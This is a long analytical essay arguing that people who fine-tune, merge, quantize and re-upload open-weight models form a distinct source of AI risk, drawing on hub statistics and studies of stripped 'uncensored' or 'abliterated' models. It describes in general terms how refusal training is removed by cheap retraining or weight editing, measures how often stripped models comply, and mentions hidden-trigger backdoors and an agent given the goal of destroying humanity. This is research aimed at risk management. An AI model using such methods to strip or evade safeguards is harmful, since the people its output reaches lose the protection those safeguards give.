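# Open-weight model communities as a third source of AI risk, beside AI laboratories and malicious actors

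## What happens to a model after its weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI have all released models this way. A large, loosely connected population of hobbyists, small firms, academics and volunteers has grown around these releases. They retrain the models, combine them, shrink them and post the results for other people to use. People who worry about AI risk usually focus on the laboratories that build the most capable systems, or on people who would use such systems to do harm on purpose. Most people who rework open-weight models belong to neither group. Whether they form a separate source of risk depends largely on what a developer hands over when it publishes a model and what other people can then do with it.

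A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program sets out a fixed series of calculations, and the weights determine what those calculations produce. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs trillions of words of text through the program and gradually adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. Later rounds of training turn that predictor into an assistant. Everything the model learns, from French grammar to a tendency to refuse requests for bomb recipes, is stored in the same file, so anyone with a copy of the file has the model.

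Open-source AI requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also expects developers to describe their training data in sufficient detail. Few do, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable releases it examined included the data recipe the definition calls for. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download records from 2020 to 2025, models with openly available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. The people who modify open-weight models therefore often know only in outline how the original was made.

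Running a model on one's own device is still attractive because it requires no connection or subscription. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, in places without signal.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Instead of publishing a model's weights, a company can host the model by keeping the weights on its own servers. Users send text and get text back through a website or a programming interface. Every request passes through the company's machines, so the company can intervene at several points.

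Some safeguards are part of the model. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer uses many examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals to adjust the weights until the model is likely to refuse. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less of it to reveal. Other safeguards are outside the model. A separate filter screens requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Staff and software check the logs for signs of misuse, and the company can check who its customers are and close their accounts.

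Publishing a model's weights affects its filters and its refusal training very differently. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think it valuable to release filters along with the weights, but they note that anyone who has the model can trivially run it without them. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but the recipient is free to change those weights. Researchers call a safeguard's ability to survive such changes tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues have modest hopes for it. They write that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough retraining on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this onerous.

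A stripped model is a derivative whose trained refusals somebody has deliberately removed. Makers tend to call these models "uncensored" or "abliterated". There are thousands of them, though any count depends on how openly the makers label their work.

### How people make derivatives

A derivative is any model made by altering, combining or compressing published ones. The original model is called the base model. The four common techniques for making derivatives differ greatly in cost and in how they change the weights.

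Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical notes or dialogue in the style of a fantasy novel. This can change every weight slightly. Developers use much the same procedure to teach models to refuse some requests, which is why other people can use it to remove those refusals.

Adapters make this cheaper. One layer of a model might multiply its input by a square table of numbers, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. In the popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) the modifier leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

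W′ = W + B × A

Here B has 4,096 rows and, for instance, 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full-sized table, but the modifier trains only the 65,536 entries of A and B, less than half a per cent of the original number. The result is a small file that works only with its base model. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made adapters and similar add-ons for it, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes communities that formed around libraries of artistic styles.

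Merging needs no training. In its simplest form, the modifier takes two models with the same internal layout and averages their weights. Each new weight is α × w₁ + (1 − α) × w₂, where α sets how much the first parent counts. People do this hoping to combine one parent's skill at code with the other's at conversation. Among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, merged models accounted for only 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 1.3 per cent in 2025.

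Finally, quantization rounds a model's weights to make the model smaller while preserving as much of its original behaviour as possible. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, too much for almost any home graphics card. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 14 gigabytes, and a good gaming computer can run it. Quantization has become more common as models have grown. In the same sample of popular models, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 1.1 per cent in 2023 to 12.2 per cent in 2025.

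### Who does what

The upstream developer is the organisation that trains and releases the base model. A modifier changes the weights to get different behaviour, and may or may not publish the result. A redistributor repackages or re-uploads a model without meaning to change how it behaves, typically by quantizing it or converting it to another file format.

Redistributors get less attention than the other two, but they supply many of the copies people download. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), people have posted 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a compact format for running models on personal computers, and the Qwen team itself published 54 of them. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads in the records behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The roles overlap. Unsloth,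 for example, publishes quantized copies as well as versions that it has prepared for others to fine-tune. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer survey, lists it as the third-largest source of derivatives.

All of them use model hubs, websites that store models and let users share them. Hugging Face, by far the most important hub, counted 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was buying the company for $12.9 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the platform open to everyone (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). Nvidia said that more than 200,000 companies rely on the hub. Many of these are application builders, who put a model inside a product such as a customer-service chat or a writing tool. The end user types a question into the product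 and may not know which model produces the answer or who has altered that model.

In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn survey. A repository is the folder and web page that hold one model, dataset or application.

### The family trees

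*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the fullest picture of how derivatives descend from one another. The researchers used Hugging Face's programming interface to collect the metadata of all 1.86 million models then public on the site. This metadata includes labels for things like a model's task, language and licence. Uploaders can also name the model's parent and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge. The researchers drew an arrow from each declared parent to each of its children to build family trees, though some are strictly networks because a merge has two or more parents. They then downloaded the model cards, the pages on which makers are supposed to explain what a model is for, how well it performs and what risks it carries.

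One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree contained IBM's original and 146 derivatives, many from outside developers. Eighteen of these were made directly from the original, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantizations. None of the thirteen quantizations had derivatives of their own, and only two of the five fine-tunes did. One of those two had far more than the other, and its branches brought the tree to five generations. The tree is small compared with others in the data, where some lines of descent ran to nearly forty generations.

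Distance from the root matters because models' properties change from parent to child, mostly in one direction, and licences are the clearest example. In 15 per cent of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 per cent of the changes followed that order, broadly from restrictive company licences towards permissive ones and towards copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence, and it forbids certain uses, including sexually explicit content. The replacement is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences that contain no such terms.

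Some of these licence changes may well breach the original agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that uploaders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. But an uploader who picked a familiar licence without reading the parent model's would leave the same record. Still, 85 per cent of child models keep the licence they inherited.

Documentation also gets shorter. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which a fine-tuning tool inserts by default. A warning from the upstream developer reaches someone who downloads a great-grandchild model only if it remains in the card at every generation.

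Laufer and colleagues treated model metadata as a kind of DNA and measured how much the labels of two models overlapped. Related models were more alike than unrelated ones, but siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same base, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If the differences came from random copying errors, siblings would resemble their parent more. It seems that people who fine-tune the same base model tend to change it in similar ways, or at least to describe it in similar ways, though shared software that fills in the labels could explain part of the likeness. The study examined labels and documents, not weights or model behavior, and it covers only the parentage that uploaders declared, which leaves out many real relationships.

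The number of public models on the Hugging Face hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to summer survey figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). By late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960. Qwen alone had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to 凤凰网.

These totals make the activity look larger than it is. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6 per cent of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The typical download is also not a chatbot. Models with under a billion parameters, a size common among tools that sort text or label pictures, make up 83 per cent of downloads where the size is known. The most downloaded model in the data of Laufer and colleagues detects explicit images, presumably for content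 moderation, so refusals are not relevant to it.

### What the developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model hosted on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same problems, OpenAI could have taken down its own page for the model, making it harder to find, but could not have reliably stopped people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

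Patching is difficult for the same reason. A developer can always publish a corrected version, and users who follow its releases may switch, but every fine-tuned or quantized derivative is a separate set of weights. If IBM repaired a flaw in Granite 3.1, the derivatives in that tree, some of them five generations down, would keep the old weights until each maker repeated the work on the new base, and some makers will already have lost interest.

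The developer also cannot monitor how a model is used, or cut off people who misuse it, once it runs on someone else's machine. With a hosted system, the developer can read the traffic, notice that someone is using the model for fraud, and close that person's account. For an open-weight model, the best public evidence of use is the download count, and Hugging Face records at most one download per user, per model, per day. A single download might come from a student who never opens the file or a company that uses it to serve a million customers.

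## The argument for a third category of risk

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over them. That alone does not make the people who modify the model a separate source of risk, since they might only contribute to risks that are already recognized. Deciding whether they are a separate source requires a standard for when one source of risk counts as separate from another.

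A risk channel is a distinct causal route to harm, with its own actors and its own points of intervention. A proposed channel must therefore pass three tests. The harm must come about through a sequence of events that the existing categories do not describe. The people involved must typically have different aims from those of laboratories or malicious actors. And there must be a way to reduce the risk that measures against laboratories and malicious actors leave out. The third test matters most, because a new category is useful only if it changes people's views on what to do. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) similarly argue that new laws for people who modify models make sense only if they would meaningfully reduce risks that rules for the original developers leave in place.

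### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk commonly divide it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system for harmful purposes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push people towards risky choices.

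One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive. To tell a structural problem from the other kinds, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, they consider the cause structural.

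Modified models do not fit neatly into the older division of AI risk into accidents, misuse and structural problems. The last step is misuse when a fraudster uses a model stripped of its safeguards, and an accident when a fine-tuned model gives a patient the wrong dose. In both cases, someone altered the model earlier. Whether the problem is structural depends on how many other people are doing the same work. If twenty people strip a popular new model in the week it comes out, persuading one of them to stop achieves almost nothing. But if only one group has fine-tuned it to give dosing advice in Swahili, the outcome depends almost entirely on that group's care. A risk channel made up of modifiers would therefore cut across the older division, because it would group harms by who could have acted earlier rather than by how they end.

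*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, starts from "threat sources", the origins or agents that could trigger harm. It lists external actors such as malicious users, internal factors such as biased training data, operational factors such as human error, and emergent behaviours that arise when AI systems interact with complex surroundings. It has no separate category for people who modify models. Instead, it puts community fine-tuning under emergent behaviour, as a cause of unpredictability, which seems odd because people choose to fine-tune models.

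The framework also sorts actors into four tiers. Ordinary users run whatever they can download. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can rework one thoroughly, and the best-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Tse and colleagues think the interaction between tiers matters more than any one tier, because a professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run. That comes close to describing a separate causal route, but the tiers classify people only by ability, so a careless volunteer and a competent fraudster can belong to the same tier.

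### The argument step by step

The case for a third channel, beside laboratories and malicious actors, has four premises:

1. After release, a developer cannot ensure that its safeguards stay in place.
2. Many of the people who modify and spread models neither work at frontier laboratories nor mean harm.
3. Some of what they do adds to the risk.
4. Measures aimed at laboratories or at wrongdoers leave much of that added risk untouched.

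If all four hold, the work of modifiers and redistributors looks like a channel of its own.

The premise about safeguards is the easiest to defend. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) describe a developer who tests a model and judges it safe enough to publish. Other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models, strip its safeguards or build it into an autonomous agent. The original test results may not hold for any of these derivatives, and nobody has to test them before use. The results can become less reliable with each generation of derivatives. Even so, a developer's safeguards still have some effect after release because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove them.

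The argument requires only that many of the people who modify open-weight models mean well, and few people would dispute that. Williams and colleagues use the broader term "downstream developer", which also covers people who build on a model without changing its weights. They include individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals, along with some malicious actors. The idea that well-meaning modifiers pose a separate problem is not new. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) described two ways in which easier fine-tuning could increase danger. First, as the cost falls, more of the people who already want to do harm will find fine-tuning worthwhile. Second, as people learn to share the cost, by pooling their computers or combining models they have each trained, capable models will come from scattered and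 perhaps anonymous groups with legitimate aims. Chan and colleagues doubted that anyone could make such groups pay for the slow, expensive safety tests expected of a large company.

The claim that modifiers add risk is harder to establish. A modifier can weaken a model's safeguards or make the model more capable, and can do either without meaning to increase risk. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of improvements made after the main training. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A redistributor makes a model easier to find and run without changing its safeguards or capabilities. None of this proves that anyone has come to harm, and Williams and colleagues admit that verifiable cases are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that this may be because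 it is so difficult to trace a harm back to a particular modification. That is plausible, but it would be a poor reason to assume the harms exist. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk something adds beyond what would exist without it. If twenty copies of a model without its safeguards are already available, another may add very little.

Existing measures are difficult to apply because the people who know the base model do not control how others modify it. An upstream developer cannot foresee every modification, and a modifier often knows too little about the base model to notice that a safeguard has been lost. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in several countries. A single participant can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor activated by a hidden trigger, and it becomes hard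 to say who is accountable. Criminal law can be used against a fraudster, usually after the harm is done, but it is little help where nobody has committed a crime.

These premises may show that laboratories and the police miss part of the risk, but they do not show that anyone else could reduce it. A risk that nobody can reduce fails the test of intervention, so the case for a third category also depends on whether tracing derivatives, setting rules for hosts or building community norms can work.

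### What large numbers do to small risks

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people can add much risk even when they are careful. Suppose that several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and that each will take it only if it seems good for the world on balance. Some will judge the step too favourably and others too harshly. If the step is harmful, a single over-optimistic person is enough to make it happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who was among many people in a position to introduce rabbits to Australia. In 1859 he brought over a dozen or two European rabbits, believing that they "could do little harm and might provide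 a touch of home".

In the mathematical version, the step has a true value V, and each of N people sees V plus a random error. Each acts if the result looks positive. When V is negative, call the chance that any one person wrongly sees it as positive p. The chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 per cent.

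The same formula gives a rough estimate of the risk of accidental harm from a large community of modifiers. If 1,000 people each publish derivatives, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing something seriously harmful by mistake, the chance of at least one harmful release is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 100 people it is about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is close to certain. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and the real one is unknown. But a risk of error that would be acceptable in one small firm can still make a harmful release likely across a large community.

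This calculation's weak point is its assumption that modifiers make mistakes independently. They often start from the same base model, use the same software and train on the same public datasets, so their mistakes tend to coincide. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 make the same choice, the chance of at least one harmful release drops from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but if it happens, all 1,000 release a harmful model at once. The expected number of harmful releases is one in both cases. Shared tools therefore make failures rarer but larger, and they give anyone trying to prevent them a single place to start.

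*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, accepts their mathematics but points out that their result requires people to act only on their own impressions. A more thoughtful person would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else has acted, and that everyone else's restraint suggests they saw something wrong. The paper works through a case with fifteen people whose impressions are right three times in four. In equilibrium, someone with a favourable impression acts only about 15 per cent of the time. By the same formulas, the chance that someone takes a harmful step falls from about 99 per cent to about 43 per cent, and adding more people barely changes that figure. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss this kind of reasoning, but doubt that many people could do it in practice. Modifiers would find it especially hard, because a model hub shows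 what people have uploaded but not what others decided to withhold.

Modifiers also don't all face the same decision. The curse applies to a shared choice, such as whether to publish a stripped version of a powerful new model. A thousand people working on unrelated projects just have a thousand separate chances to make a mistake. The formula is also a poor fit for people who strip models on purpose, since they intend to publish the result and their chance of doing so is far higher than 1 in 1,000. Most bad releases would reach hardly anyone, because a small fraction of repositories receives almost all downloads.

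Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool what they know, demand a larger apparent benefit as the group grows, or defer to a law, a vote or a shared rule even when they privately disagree with it. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1, a member should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. They concede that history does not clearly favour such conformity, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this point to object to the whole principle. The objection has some force for open-weight models, because a rule strict enough to stop every bad release would also stop someone from adapting a model to a minority language. It has less force against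 a narrow rule for the few releases that could do serious damage, particularly as nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

### Three reasons to reject the category

One objection is that people who modify open-weight models only supply tools for misuse. Serious harm usually requires someone who intends it, and a model stripped of its safeguards is one tool that person might use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes roughly this view. It discusses the removal of safeguards as a way of enabling malicious use and singles out "highly motivated malicious actors" as the concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest. On this view, hobbyists contribute to misuse as careless gun dealers contribute to gun crime, and they don't need a separate category of risk.

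For the gravest dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, this objection seems largely right. The harm depends on a rare and determined person, and the modifier saves that person some work. Even then, the modifier calls for a different remedy, because the threat of prison for fraud or terrorism does not deter someone who intends neither. The objection also does not apply when nobody misuses the model, as when a medical model gives wrong answers.

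Another objection is that the real cause is the developer's decision to release a base model, because every derivative depends on it. That decision is also the easier one to control, since a few wealthy organisations make it, while many thousands of people make the later ones. Toh and Jain argue for keeping the most capable models off the public internet and giving vetted organisations access that the provider can monitor and withdraw. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses agreed danger thresholds, and they recommend releasing others in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI gave first to vetted security partners. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

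This is the strongest objection for future frontier models, because hobbyists cannot alter weights that a developer keeps to itself. It is much weaker for models that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model later turns out to be too dangerous, the response has to shift from the developer to the wider ecosystem. Toh and Jain would keep open weights for educational models and some research models, so even their stricter regime would leave plenty of models to modify. An event can also have more than one cause. A car maker's decision to sell cars is a cause of every crash, but countries still require drivers to have licences.

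The remaining objection comes from a debate about loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own course and nobody can stop or correct it. Most researchers working to prevent this assume that whoever runs the system wants to stay in control and will take basic precautions. Somebody who builds an autonomous agent on an open-weight model may not want control or take those precautions. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early agent program the goals of destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The program did no serious damage, but the case suggests that somebody will try whatever a model makes possible.

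Many researchers have regarded loss of control as mainly a laboratory problem because they expect laboratories' own models to stay ahead of open ones. Laboratories would then see dangerous behaviour first and could warn everyone else before open models catch up. Each step of this argument is doubtful. A company under commercial pressure may not report what it finds, and researchers do not agree on what evidence would amount to a serious warning. If most developers stopped publishing weights and one carried on, its model might be enough to cause a loss of control. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months, which would leave little time to respond, and any restriction would have to work worldwide.

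A better reply is that even if some people run dangerous systems with no safeguards, the world is safer if other developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have models they have aligned or can control. This reply does not depend on anyone raising the alarm. The aligned or controlled models could defend against attacks from the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research. A researcher can therefore work on precautions for willing developers without believing that all developers will adopt them.

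The argument depends on whether a lead in capability turns into protection quickly enough. A laboratory may have a model that can find and repair software flaws, but a hospital with old computers benefits only once someone has installed the repairs. Tse and colleagues think open weights could help, since defenders can run and adapt the models themselves, but only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

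Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* also discusses it separately from open-weight misuse, in connection with laboratories that automate their own research. The lack of evidence about today's models is weak grounds for conclusions about more capable ones, but it is a good reason not to base the case for a third category of risk on loss of control. The defensive argument also has limits, since even the most powerful laboratory model does not help a patient who gets bad advice from a small model on a clinic's laptop.

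### Five cases

Suppose a novelist, tired of a model that refuses to write murder scenes, strips out its refusals and uploads the result, and a fraudster later uses it to write scam letters to pensioners. The fraud is misuse, but the novelist did not intend it and could have prevented it by keeping the file private, or by training the model to write violent fiction while still refusing to help with scams. The host could also have acted. The case passes all three tests, though perhaps only narrowly. If the fraudster could have picked any of a dozen similar models, the novelist's restraint would have protected no one, and only a change in general practice among modifiers would help.

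A careless medical fine-tune is a clearer example. A volunteer trains a model on old clinical notes, checks that its answers sound professional and publishes it without testing the doses it recommends. Nobody acted maliciously, and the developer of the base model never saw the notes. The volunteer is best placed to prevent harm, followed by anyone who reviews the model before a clinic adopts it. A sceptic could fairly call this ordinary product safety, since a firm building a medical app on a hosted model might make the same mistake. But other people can merge the volunteer's model into theirs, or fine-tune it further, and carry the error into products whose users have never heard of the original.

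An automatic re-uploader uses a script to find popular models, convert them to a compact format and post the copies, without anyone judging each model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes one largely automated account that had posted 364 copies of stripped models in a collection of more than 26,000. The copies have no new abilities, but they are easier to run and stay online if the original disappears. Such accounts belong in the channel, so a definition limited to people who change a model's behaviour would be too narrow. The unilateralist's curse does not explain these uploads, because nobody weighed up the release and misjudged it. A filter in the script or a rule on the hub could deal with them.

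A criminal who downloads a base model, removes its safeguards at home and uses it for extortion falls outside the channel, because the intention is malicious and the modified model doesn't pass through anyone else's hands. The existing categories cover this case, since the response is for the police to catch the criminal or for the laboratory to think harder about its next release. But the boundary depends on where the criminal got the model. If a hobbyist supplied a ready-made version, the hobbyist's part is the same as the novelist's.

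A firm that commissions a model with its refusals removed is the hardest actor to classify by intention. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid an independent modifier to produce one, and 10a Labs counted 73 re-uploads of it by other people. Such a firm is not a frontier laboratory and need not wish anyone harm, but it knows the refusals are missing because it paid to have them removed. A test that recognised only malice and innocence would therefore not cover it. A regulator can deal with the firm's paid service much as with any other company's, because the firm has an address, customers and a bank account. The regulator could not recall the 73 copies in the same way, because they are held by people who never signed a contract with the firm.

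## Deliberate removal of safeguards, and attempts to make them last

The argument for a third category assumes that a developer cannot ensure that its safeguards stay in place after release. This is plainly true of separate filters, so the argument depends on whether it is also true of refusal training. If developers could make refusal training permanent, other people could fine-tune, merge and compress a model without making it more likely to help with harm, and much of the argument would fail.

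### Why refusals come off

A model picks up most of its knowledge before refusal training begins, from text that includes chemistry textbooks, security manuals and accounts of famous frauds. Refusal training uses far less material and leaves most of that knowledge intact. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to undo a fairly small, recent change, without adding anything dangerous to the model. Removing knowledge is much harder, and Casper and colleagues note that developers struggle to do so once a model has absorbed it.

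Most of the findings on removing safeguards date from 2023 and 2024. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), several teams found that a little further training undoes refusals, and one team removed most refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Others found that refusal depends heavily on a single pattern in a model's internal activity, and that editing the weights can suppress it. Models altered in this second way are called "abliterated".

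A model stripped of its safeguards answers plainly worded requests, and its user needn't know how it was changed. Jailbreaking, by contrast, means wording a request so that an intact model answers something it would normally refuse. This takes some skill, and a company that hosts its model can block the jailbreaks it discovers.

### How often stripped models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 stripped models and 5 unmodified ones, all small enough to run on powerful home hardware. Each received the same 50 requests, on subjects from fraud and illegal drugs to election disinformation. Sokhansanj drafted the requests with an AI model, edited them by hand, and avoided the standard test sets in case the makers of stripped models had trained on them. Another AI model graded the answers. Sokhansanj also graded 300 of them by hand, and the two sets of grades matched 99.7 per cent of the time on whether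 the model had complied.

On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests and the stripped models with 80.0 per cent. For plainly harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75 per cent. It rose least for requests to produce racist or sexist material, perhaps because the people who strip models are less interested in such material.

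The 20 stripped models came from a wider range of families than the 5 they were compared with, so this was not a before-and-after test. One of the 5, a DeepSeek model, already complied with 39 per cent of requests. Some of the requests are also unsafe only by a particular government's standards. One asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese content rules forbid but most other countries allow. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. But the stripped models still failed to comply about a fifth of the time, so the label "uncensored" somewhat overstates how compliant they are.

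In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported results from the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single question, with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards removed that anyone could download, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

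Two models are a very small sample, so the results across all 27 are more informative. Only 57 per cent of answers were full refusals, and in another 15 per cent the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, with the same technical content, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Stripping therefore removes safeguards that already failed often, and it helps someone with a good cover story less than someone who openly states a harmful purpose.

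Neither test shows whether a determined person could strip the safeguards from any given model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined this directly. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. For each combination of model and attack, they searched dozens of settings and kept the most harmful result. They only counted a result if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

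At least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Without the limit on lost performance, the search can turn up models that are merely broken. For example, the attack that produced the most harmful-looking answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also cut its score on the general test from 59 to 18 per cent.

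The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes all 21 as leading models, which overstates their status a little. None has more than about 8 billion parameters, the smallest has 0.6 billion, and five are versions of one Llama model that researchers had hardened against tampering. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger models and found them no more resistant. Under one attack, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion.

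The biggest open-weight models are many times larger and need far more than a gaming computer to run. Researchers have selectively removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, but at that scale the process is less certain and more likely to damage the model. The premise about safeguards is therefore well supported for refusals in models that hobbyists can run at home. The evidence from the largest models also supports it but is much more limited.

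### Willing, accurate or newly able

Removing a model's refusals establishes only that it refuses less. People often confuse this with the claims that its answers are correct and that it can do something dangerous that the original could not. A stripped model will answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, but the quality of the answer depends on what the base model learned, and a small model may well make something up.

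Stripping can also make answers worse. Outright damage seems uncommon. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6 per cent of the stripped models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6 per cent were errors, but the test did not measure whether fluent answers were correct. Other researchers have measured lost performance in stripped models and changes in how they behave on tasks unrelated to refusal.

*TamperBench* found that, after tampering, the Llama 3 versions that Meta had trained as assistants refused about as often as the raw versions without that training. The assistant versions still scored as more harmful, particularly at the smallest size, apparently because they wrote better answers. The training that makes a model useful to ordinary people also makes it more useful to someone who has got past the refusals.

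*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tests from FAR.AI, measures willingness and accuracy separately and then multiplies them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate comes from open-ended harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy comes from a separate test of hazardous knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact model complies with 20 per cent of requests and gets 60 per cent of the knowledge questions right. Its score is the product of the two, 0.12. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90 per cent but lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, the score becomes 0.45. In the toolkit, the safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.33.

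FAR.AI applied this to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the gap widened with size. Sokhansanj found that some stripped models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion. The two results are compatible, because a small model can comply as readily as a large one but have much less knowledge. Stripping therefore becomes more serious as open-weight models improve, even if nobody gets any better at it.

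The product of compliance and accuracy is a rough estimate. It assumes the two are unrelated, but a model might comply mostly with easy requests. Passing a knowledge test is also different from helping someone through a real project. A direct measurement would need realistic requests and experts to judge the answers, which is expensive and, for weapons, awkward to publish.

Giving a model a new dangerous ability takes more than removing its refusals. A modifier would have to train it on the dangerous task or connect it to tools and information that make up for what it lacks. Both are possible, but the training requires suitable data, expertise and money. Someone who only wants a model that will write violent fiction has no reason to add such an ability.

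### Training models to resist tampering

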